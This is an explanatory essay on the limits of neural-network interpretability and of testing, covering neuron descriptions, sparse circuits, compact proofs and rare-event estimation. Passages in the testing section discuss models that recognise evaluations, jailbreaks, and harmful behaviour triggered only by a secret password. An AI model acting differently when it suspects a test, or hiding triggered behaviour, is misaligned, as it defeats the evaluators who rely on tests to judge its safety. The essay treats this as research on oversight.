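Intel's engineers had their chip's design to work from. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examined how much people could learn about a chip by using the methods neuroscientists use on brains. Jonas and Kording simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, an old processor found in the Atari 2600 games console, as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They were responding to a common belief among neuroscientists that the field's main problem is a lack of data. With the simulated chip, they could record everything and repeat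 any experiment exactly.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each of a chip's transistors in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the three video games tested, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped only one game. A transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong* does some simple job that the other games happen not to need at that point, so it would be wrong to conclude that it is specific to *Donkey Kong*.

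They also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. Several transistors tracked brightness closely, though none of them functioned to represent it. Another method summarised the activity of the whole chip as a few patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but Jonas and Kording recognised them because they already knew how the chip worked. They concluded that many of the methods, "when used naïvely", don't produce a meaningful understanding.

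The word "naïvely" leaves room for the objection that three video games make a poor set of experiments, because each one uses nearly everything the chip can do. A better experimenter could run a program that only adds, change one number at a time, and see which transistors respond when a digit carries. She would also study what the chip does with a single instruction, instead of looking for the transistor that *Donkey Kong* needs. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how researchers might work up from transistors to modules, find out what each module does, and use the wiring to build an explanation that would satisfy an electrical engineer.

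The study therefore shows that complete data and popular methods may not be enough, but it doesn't show that every method would fail. It is still a serious warning for interpretability researchers, who also switch off components and look for ones that track a concept. People designed the 6502 with modules, and these methods largely missed them. Stanford points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy of modules, and the same is true of most of a large neural network.

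### Is the comparison with AI fair?

When a chip divides incorrectly, engineers can identify which cell of the table is wrong because they know what it should contain. JPL's investigators could point to a sentence missing from a document. A trained circuit has no document specifying what it should do. Researchers can describe what it seems to do, but if it then does something else, this shows that their description was wrong, not that the circuit is faulty.

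Engineers also choose where parts meet. A wing joins the body at known points, and an adder in a chip receives its numbers on known wires. Researchers know a neural network's wiring exactly too, but one neuron may receive signals from thousands of others, and nobody has decided what those signals should mean. Careful engineers once lost a lander because they overlooked one signal between two parts, even though they had only a short list of signals to check.

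A single wing test covers a whole range of conditions, because a wing that survives 150% of the limit load will normally survive any smaller load of the same kind. Tests of chips and neural networks don't carry over in this way. A Pentium that divided billions of pairs of numbers correctly could fail on the next pair. Requests to a chatbot can't be ranked on a scale like load, and a model that handles a difficult request may fail on an easier one. Chip makers addressed the problem by proving properties of their designs, but AI developers can't yet do this for what a large network has learned.

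The difference between designed and trained systems may not be permanent, because people can discover specifications and interfaces that nobody wrote. Biologists worked out what the heart is for without a designer's notes, and the researchers who studied curve detectors understood them well enough to build one by hand. Developers can also try to create such structure during training, for example by forcing a network to use few connections, or by training separate networks that exchange only messages that people have defined. But an interface between two networks leaves the inside of each as hard to understand as before.

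Some critics of interpretability use this reply to argue against it. If the principles inside a network are simple enough for people to recognise, engineers might do better to build a system from those principles than to search for them in a network that nobody designed. But people may need to study the network to find the principles, especially for tasks such as spotting a pedestrian, Hinton's example.

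A fair comparison would require evidence about networks like the evidence Airbus had about its wing. Researchers would describe what each important part does and what inputs it needs, and other people would check those descriptions on inputs the researchers hadn't used. The network would keep working when a part was replaced with a different one that fit the same description. Researchers would also use the descriptions to predict what the whole network will do in new conditions, and publish the predictions before running the tests. Predictions as close as Airbus's would be impressive.

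They would also need to test their methods on systems that are already understood, as Jonas and Kording recommend, to find out how often the methods give a convincing but wrong answer. Finally, they would have to state which conditions their descriptions cover and have a way to detect when the network is operating outside those conditions. Ariane 5's engineers had both the old software and the new flight path, and could have found the mismatch by testing them together on the ground.

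## Whether the parts of a trained network can be understood and added up

Airbus's engineers already knew what the parts of their wing were, but researchers who want comparable evidence about a neural network have to find its parts before they can describe them. They then have to show that the descriptions add up to what the network does. They could describe the parts successfully and still fail at this last step, just as a person can know what every word in a contract means without knowing what she has agreed to. Most of the excitement about interpretability in late 2026 was about describing the parts.

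### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to the startup Goodfire, published a long essay arguing that networks are much more readable than the field had believed. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

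The essay argues against superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to that theory, a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated things in the same one, combining those that don't interfere with each other. If so, the combinations are close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate them, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study anything.

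Cammarata helped establish this view and now thinks its best-known evidence was a mistake. Researchers used to investigate a neuron by synthesising the image that activated it most. Because InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, the synthetic images tended to fill with whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team kept the synthetic images closer to real ones and also looked at what reduced the neuron's output. They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. An article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat among the things that activate it. Balls, wheels and other round objects suppress it.

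This description is better than "cats and cars" because it covers cases the old label would have missed, such as the fireboat. But "V shape" is also loose, since almost any photograph contains a V somewhere. A fair test would count the V-shaped things that don't activate the neuron as well as those that do.

The essay's most impressive result comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added design changes that engineers had since adopted to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions remained easy to interpret, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger version had several neurons.

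He also cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks used superposition to cope with a shortage of neurons, those ten should have been hard to interpret. According to 雷峰网, each was interpretable but more general. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

That is strong evidence against superposition in this image model, but the 99–100% figure comes from the improved network. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, although he thinks the messy neurons had come to respond to neighbouring features rather than arbitrary mixtures. Readability therefore depends on how engineers build a network, so a hospital would have to check the specific network it plans to use.

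He calls this growth recursive generalisation. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense to someone who watched it happen, but someone who knew only the first label would not have predicted the last.

### What the 90% figure counts

Earlier attempts to describe neurons in language models had little success. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In a small model that Anthropic studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability scale, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

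Cammarata's new estimate is that about 90% of neuron *poles* in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative. Researchers describe the two poles separately because later layers can react differently to a large positive output and a large negative one. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can produce both, unlike a neuron that turns negative totals into zero. It calculates two totals, passes the first through a function that nearly erases negative values, and multiplies the result by the second. If the totals are 3 and 2, the output is roughly 6, and if they are 3 and −2, it is roughly −6.

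Counting each pole separately raises the success rate. A neuron that responds to sailing at one pole and tax law at the other counts as two successes, although it would be polysemantic by the older standard. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9).

Of the remaining poles, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns readers not to rely too heavily on these figures, because they depend on how many weak responses a researcher includes and what she counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so she could say the same neuron has one job or three.

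### Testing the descriptions

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts. A component called a router sends each word to only a few experts.

For each word, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose by 2.9%. Most neurons therefore contribute little to predicting any given word, so explaining a prediction requires understanding far fewer of them.

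But small changes in loss can hide larger changes in ability. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that rule, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to training the model with a little over half the compute. And because loss is an average, a rare ability could disappear while the loss barely changed.

The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). They allowed the same 2.9% rise and counted the neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number matters more than the share to anyone who has to combine the explanations.

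The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% left out one expert that processes every word. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router sent similar words to the same expert, so each neuron received only a narrow range of text. The group hadn't yet checked whether this was true of Goodfire's model.

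Tigges and colleagues then asked what the strong activations were for. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct uses. Most neurons had only one mode or one dominant mode. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. A description of that neuron that left out tornadoes would be right nearly every time, but wrong when the rare mode was active.

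AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to say whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word. Putting the simulation in place of the neuron recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.
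- A model used the description to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because even a vague description can separate a passage about Colorado from a random one. Separating Colorado from Wyoming would be harder. The simulation test is more demanding, because the network has to run on the description. More than a quarter of the damage remained in that test, even though it covered only strong activations. The test of writing new text provides good evidence of a different kind, because the descriptions had to work beyond the examples that produced them.

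*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody expected. Descriptions drawn from ordinary text therefore need testing on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's rules, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes that, at a minimum, people should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

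### How 90% and 0.01% can both be true

Other researchers were less excited than Altman. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Hilton, who made the 0.01% estimate, thought it gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

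Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be correct for the same network. Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 neurons each, and every neuron in the first layer connects to every neuron in the second, making a million connections. If researchers have labelled 1,800 of the 2,000 neurons, they have described 90% of the neurons. If they have also worked out what 100 of the connections contribute to the network's answers, they have explained 0.01% of the connections. Hilton may have had some other measure in mind, but any measure of how the parts produce the behaviour will probably give a much lower figure than a count of labels.

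Cammarata agrees that some readers took the essay too far, and says it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the difficulty may lie in the residual stream, a running list of numbers through which a language model's layers communicate, each reading from it and adding to it. Linsefors expects the neurons to be free of superposition, partly because mixing features there would create too much noise, but expects the residual stream to be compressed in a way similar to superposition, because far more information has to fit into it. If so, the premise about the parts could be sound even though the premise about their connections is not.

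### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of spots without correcting for chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 spots in a dead fish's brain and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, she should expect about 50 false positives.

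*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers similar findings about neural networks. Researchers have used probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction to find plausible explanations inside networks with random weights. In the paper's demonstration, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activity appeared to track whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on that activity could partly tell positive reviews from negative ones.

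Correcting for chance removes the false correlations, but the probe can still succeed on a random network. Such a network turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different numbers, and the probe can learn which numbers go with which reviews. Its success shows only that the information is present, not that the network worked it out or uses it.

As with causal abstraction, researchers can guard against this by comparing the network with randomised copies. If the real network scores higher than all of 20 random copies, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Tigges and colleagues also include random directions in their comparisons. This is a useful control for claims about neurons, because if agents could describe a random direction as well as a neuron, good descriptions would be no reason to think that neurons are the network's natural parts.

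*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a more serious problem that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Suppose a network contains two equally simple parts, A and B, each of which can do a task without the other. Two researchers look for the smallest circuit that does the task. If one finds A and the other finds B, neither can show from these results that the other is wrong. The paper cites exhaustive studies of toy networks in which many incompatible circuits remained even after researchers kept only the smallest ones that matched the network's behaviour.

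More targeted experiments can help. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both stops the network from doing the task, which neither researcher's explanation predicted. When experiments can't narrow the explanations to one, the paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, as a pollster reports a margin of error.

Such a list may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust the network. If every explanation on it implies that the network never outputs a negative number, she doesn't need to know which one is correct. The list is not enough when the explanations agree on all the tested inputs but disagree on the ones she is worried about.

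A test with two separate teams could settle whether people can describe the parts. One team would write descriptions of neurons from ordinary text, and the other would test them on unfamiliar prompts, on passages chosen to be confusingly similar, and on weak activations as well as strong ones. If the descriptions did far better in many models than descriptions of random directions and of neurons in randomised networks, it would be hard to deny that neurons are describable parts. If random directions did about as well, the 90% figure would reflect the ingenuity of the agents writing the descriptions more than the network itself. As a first step, inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that figure.

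### Two circuits

Even if we could describe every neuron perfectly, we might not be able to work out from those descriptions what the network does. The best evidence on this question so far comes from circuits for single tasks.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together do roughly this:

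1. Some heads notice that "John" appears twice.
2. Others use that result to steer attention away from "John".
3. The last group, called name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

To test whether these heads were sufficient, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences, so that it carried no information about who did what. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". They also removed the same groups of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar for random groups, but when the researchers searched for the groups that would make them differ most, they found large differences, so the circuit was still missing something. The circuit also includes only attention heads, and the model's layers of neurons ran as usual throughout.

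Gao's team at OpenAI changed the network instead. Their *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections rather than thousands. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

The circuit for matching a closing quotation mark to the opening one uses two neurons, five channels of the residual stream, and two channels of one attention operation. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and the other registers whether it is single or double. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still does the task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at it when the circuit's few connections are deleted.

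This is much closer to the four-premise argument than Wang's result is. The parts have known functions, a person can draw every connection, and the behaviour follows from ordinary arithmetic. But closing a quotation is a very simple task. For the slightly harder task of tracking a variable's data type, the team could give only a partial explanation, though that explanation still predicted what the model would do. Large parts of the sparse models remain unexplained.

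*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a post by a member of the team, says that sparse models are so expensive to train and run that the team doubts anyone will ever build a leading model this way. For a given size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model can be both more capable and easier to interpret, but the team had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team hopes eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, and has preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

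Wang's team studied a network that hadn't been built to be interpretable, and their explanation of it had gaps. OpenAI got a nearly complete explanation by training a network to be explainable, and Cammarata's best results also came from a network with an improved design. These results give developers a good reason to build networks with interpretability in mind, but they offer little help to people who have to judge the models already in use.

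### Networks that repair themselves

OpenAI showed that its circuit was necessary by deleting it. That test is less reliable in ordinary networks. When Wang's team removed the name movers, which they had expected to be essential, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had been contributing little took over the copying.

Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Tom McGrath and colleagues, who named the hydra effect in 2023, found it even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout therefore can't be the only explanation.

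Self-repair means that a part can matter a great deal even though removing it changes almost nothing. Similarly, unplugging a hospital's main pump would have little effect if a backup started automatically. Researchers can remove the backups too if they know which parts they are, but finding them can mean testing many combinations, and even 144 heads form more than 10,000 pairs.

Redundancy in a network also affects what people can do with an explanation. Suppose a developer finds the circuit that lets a model give instructions for making a poison, and disables it. If another part of the network can take over, the model may still give the instructions, perhaps only when someone words the request differently. The developer has to test the model again after the change, however well she understood the circuit.

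### What a proof does with the leftovers

The strictest way to add up the parts is to prove something about the whole. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for tiny networks that output the largest of a few numbers.

If a network reads four numbers, each from 0 to 63, it has 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. Running them all proves exactly how accurate the network is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who knows that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output can write a shorter proof. Roughly, she compares a few numbers at a time to check from the weights that larger ones always get enough extra attention. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways to construct such proofs on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding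 of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

But the guarantees weakened as the proofs got shorter, because no explanation accounts for the weights exactly. What remains looks like noise, and a proof has to assume the worst about it. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 3 points, and the explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 (0.1 × √100), so the network still gets the answer right. In the worst case, all 100 favor the rival and add up to 10, more than the lead. The proof can rule that case out only by examining the effects in detail, which makes it long again.

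Each further step in a calculation makes this worse, since it adds its own uncertainty to the previous step's. Gross and colleagues named these accumulating errors as a main obstacle to using the method more widely.

Later that year, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it was three times as fast as trying all 14,400 inputs. Previously published explanations of such networks had produced no useful guarantee. This is a strong argument for using the method to test explanations, because it exposed weaknesses in some that had seemed convincing. The method is still far from justifying trust in a chatbot, and researchers at Hilton's organisation hope to replace proofs with estimates that don't have to assume the worst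 case.

### Fifty neurons in a chain

Similar arithmetic applies to verbal descriptions. Suppose a model reaches an answer through a chain of 50 neurons, and each description has a 0.97 chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the reliability rule for machines gives the chance that the whole chain is correct:

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

To be 99% sure of the whole chain, a researcher would need each description to be correct with a probability of about 0.9998.

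This may be too harsh. A description can be slightly wrong without changing the answer. For example, a neuron described as responding to ships might also respond to ferries. Networks often have several routes to the same answer, so one mistaken link doesn't necessarily invalidate the explanation. The mistakes also may not be independent. If all 50 descriptions are right for ordinary text and wrong for the same unusual 3%, the chain is correct 97% of the time.

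That last possibility is only partly reassuring, since people most want the explanation for unusual inputs. The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the researcher has found the right 50 neurons and understood how they connect. If each of the 49 links between them also has a 0.97 chance of being right, the figure drops to about 0.05. A chain of 50 is also short for a model that needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to process one word.

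Measurements on real models suggest that the losses are large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing a single layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The language model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit that runs through several layers would require several autoencoders at once, which Bushnaq expected to do more damage still. Descriptions of neurons may do better than the autoencoders of 2024, but the 73% in Goodfire's simulation test is also a result for individual neurons, not for a network in which descriptions have replaced all of them.

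Some of the people best placed to work out how a trained network's parts add up have turned to other work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year it has moved towards problems that affect safety now or will within 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels. Fewer people are therefore trying to add up the parts, but this isn't evidence that it's impossible, since Lindsey's main reason for the change is that the need for safety work has become urgent.

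A version of Gao's substitution test on a whole network would settle the matter. Researchers would replace the activity of every neuron at once with what its description predicts, and measure how much of the model's ability remained. They would also use the descriptions to predict some surprising behaviour before anyone had seen it. If the model still worked nearly as well and the predictions came true, it would be fair to say that its parts add up. If the descriptions of single neurons kept improving but the substituted network kept failing, the descriptions would have to be missing something essential about how the neurons combine.

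## What testing misses and whether inside knowledge can supply it

Until someone shows that understanding the parts of a large network explains how the whole behaves, people have to judge the network mostly by its behavior in tests. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much to trust a system that has passed every test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester tries n requests chosen at random. The chance that she sees no failures is

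(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If p is the true failure rate, the chance of a clean run of n tests drops to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. So if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time. After a clean run, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

She needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, or about 474,000 if one of them fails. By this rule, the Shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger ruled out only failure rates above about 12%, while NASA's managers believed the rate was 1 in 100,000.

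Testing a chatbot on 300,000 short requests is cheap, but one that passed every test could still fail ten times a day if it received a million requests a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were wrong dates, but not if they were working instructions for a weapon.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the classic argument that testing can't feasibly measure the rate of much rarer failures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software that keeps an aircraft in the air may need to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, establishing that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing on a thousand computers in parallel would still take about 340 years.

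Butler and Finelli also ruled out two obvious shortcuts. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but nobody can check the extrapolation at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing. Engineers can also run several separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. But the failure rates multiply only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would also take too much testing.

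Their argument concerns testing alone, and the seL4 developers got past it with proofs.

### Tests that don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws requests at random from the conditions of use. With AI, those conditions can change as soon as the model is released.

Suppose a certain style of request makes a model misbehave half the time, and one test request in a million has that style. The model has about an 86% chance of passing 300,000 tests without a failure. If someone then posts that style online and one real request in a hundred uses it, the model will fail once in 200 requests, although nothing inside it has changed. Shen's contract account allows for this by having people specify the range of inputs, but a company that lets strangers type anything can't keep their inputs within that range.

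A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Suppose a developer reads a model's written reasoning and finds that, in 95% of the tests, the model considered that it might be in a test.

This wouldn't mean that the model was certain, or that the thought changed its behavior. To judge how much the tests reveal about ordinary use, the developer would need to know how often the model has the same thought with real users. If the thought that it might be in a test is just as common there, it doesn't distinguish testing from ordinary use. If the thought is rare there, nearly all the tests were run under a condition that seldom occurs in ordinary use.

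Suppose the developer ran 10,000 tests and saw no misbehaviour. Taken together, the tests put the misbehaviour rate below 0.03%. But if suspicion affects behaviour, only 500 of them bear on how the model acts when it isn't suspicious, and 500 clean tests put that rate only below 0.6%. Even that limit may be too low, because the model may have had suspicions it didn't express, and the 500 cases may have been the least tempting ones.

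Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations, but these seldom give a model the chance to do something terrible. A test that does offer that chance may look staged because of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) gives this as a reason to look inside models, since a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", situations set up to tempt it. Anthropic made an early attempt to address the problem from the inside by steering Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness.

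Amodei has a similar hope about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. At present, developers learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it. Amodei suggests that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, has turned this hope into a problem with a numerical answer. Wu and Hilton (2024) call it low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model, a precise description of its possible inputs, and a yes-or-no property of its output, researchers have to estimate how often the output has that property when that happens too rarely for random sampling to find.

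One proposal for dealing with a model that behaves well only in tests is to describe a range of inputs so wide that every situation the model might meet has some probability, however tiny. An estimate of how often the model would do something catastrophic across that range would cover situations that no tester thought of. The estimate would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model couldn't cause one by accident.

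Their experiments were much more modest. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled Spanish. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token (a word or fragment of a word) as the most likely to come next. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each method to roughly 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually never produce the token.

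Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for how much the search raised the frequency of those inputs. Suppose a model produces the token whenever a certain word appears, and that word appears in one input in a million. A researcher who puts the word into half her inputs will see the token half the time. Inputs with the word are now 500,000 times as common as they should be, so she divides her result by 500,000 and gets one in a million. One method adjusts each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk, changing one input token at a time, and can find combinations of input tokens that produce the output only when they appear together.

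The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity without finding a single example. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the winning token's. The other splits the activity near the output into two components, assumes they vary independently, and recombines them in every possible pairing, which turns 65,000 real runs into about 4 billion synthetic ones.

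To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. One that is ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores about 6.7, so the formula punishes false reassurance more heavily. These are the average losses:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
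| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All four methods beat the constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling. But in the four-layer model, even the best did slightly worse than a method whose estimates were always ten times too high. The scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model.

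The methods that search for examples performed best, and they are a cleverer kind of testing. They use the network's internals to decide what to try next, as the tester did with the spoons, but they still have to find an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be hopeless. If a program scrambles its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, yet anyone who understands the function can estimate that output's probability. A search would fail for the same reason to find a harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret password.

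*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same models with a method that works on their internal activity in stages. The method starts with many plausible patterns of activity, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the patterns pass the threshold at each of seven stages, the estimate is (1/10)⁷, or 1 in 10 million.

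When guessing too high and guessing too low were penalized about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones in the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombining method in the two-layer model. When guessing too low was penalized much more heavily, the recombining method did better because it tends to overestimate. A hospital worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and taking such a zero to mean "this can't happen" is the same mistake as relying on a short clean test record.

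Some of the new method's worst underestimates came from a wrong assumption about what unusual activity in the network looks like. All these experiments also concern a single token from a tiny model. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people fear involve long stretches of text or actions in the world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out.

### The matching sampling principle

The Center now has a more general goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. Roughly, it holds that for any type of network there is an estimation method, and for any particular network there is an explanation not much longer than its list of weights, such that the method and the explanation together:

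- estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would;
- take no more computing time than the sampling;
- never assume that unexamined inputs resemble the examined ones.

The Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it meets the last condition. Suppose a network takes one of about a million possible inputs and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only those hundred 1s, giving about 0.0001, until there was a structural reason to expect more. The sampling estimate is probably right here. But if the network might be behaving well because it detects the tests, it is a sensible precaution not to generalise from them.

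The Center doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as long as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would read them instead. This gets around the objection that a large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. But people would then trust the estimate partly because of the algorithm's record of behaviour, having seen it be right about other networks whose true failure rates they knew.

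The principle has had its best results with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks with random weights. Their method calculates the average and spread of each layer's activity, and how its neurons vary together, from the same statistics for the previous layer. On networks with four layers of 256 neurons, the squared error of its best versions was about 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computing.

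The method did especially well on rare events. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% when it used as much computation as about 5,700 samples. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost certainly have missed those events. But the method's advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and its most detailed version did worse than sampling in networks with eight layers. One entrant in the Center's contest to find better methods, jamesrahenry, reported that sampling was still the best approach in the first phase.

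Trained networks are harder to analyze than random ones because random weights mostly produce effects that cancel out, while training builds effects that reinforce each other. Compact proofs assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out, while the Alignment Research Center's estimates usually treat it as random noise. The noise assumption gives much tighter answers, but it is wrong if the omitted parts work together. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) makes this point about deception. No single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time would miss deception entirely. Researchers therefore need to divide a network into pieces that are both simple and unable to "conspire".

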